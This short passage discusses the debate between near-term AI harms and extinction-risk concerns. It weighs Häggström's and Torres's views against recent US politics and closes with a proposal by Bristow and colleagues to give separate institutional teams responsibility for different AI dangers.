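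American politics offers some evidence for both Häggström and Torres. The administration that dismissed the extinction warnings also withdrew protection against unintended discrimination, which fits Häggström's picture of a common opponent. But several companies that profess concern for safety are still racing to build more powerful systems, as Torres would expect. Bristow and colleagues suggest giving separate teams within one institution responsibility for different dangers, so that each can start work without first winning the argument. Somebody would still have to divide the budget between the teams, which could support the same whistleblower bill and later oppose each other over who may publish a model.
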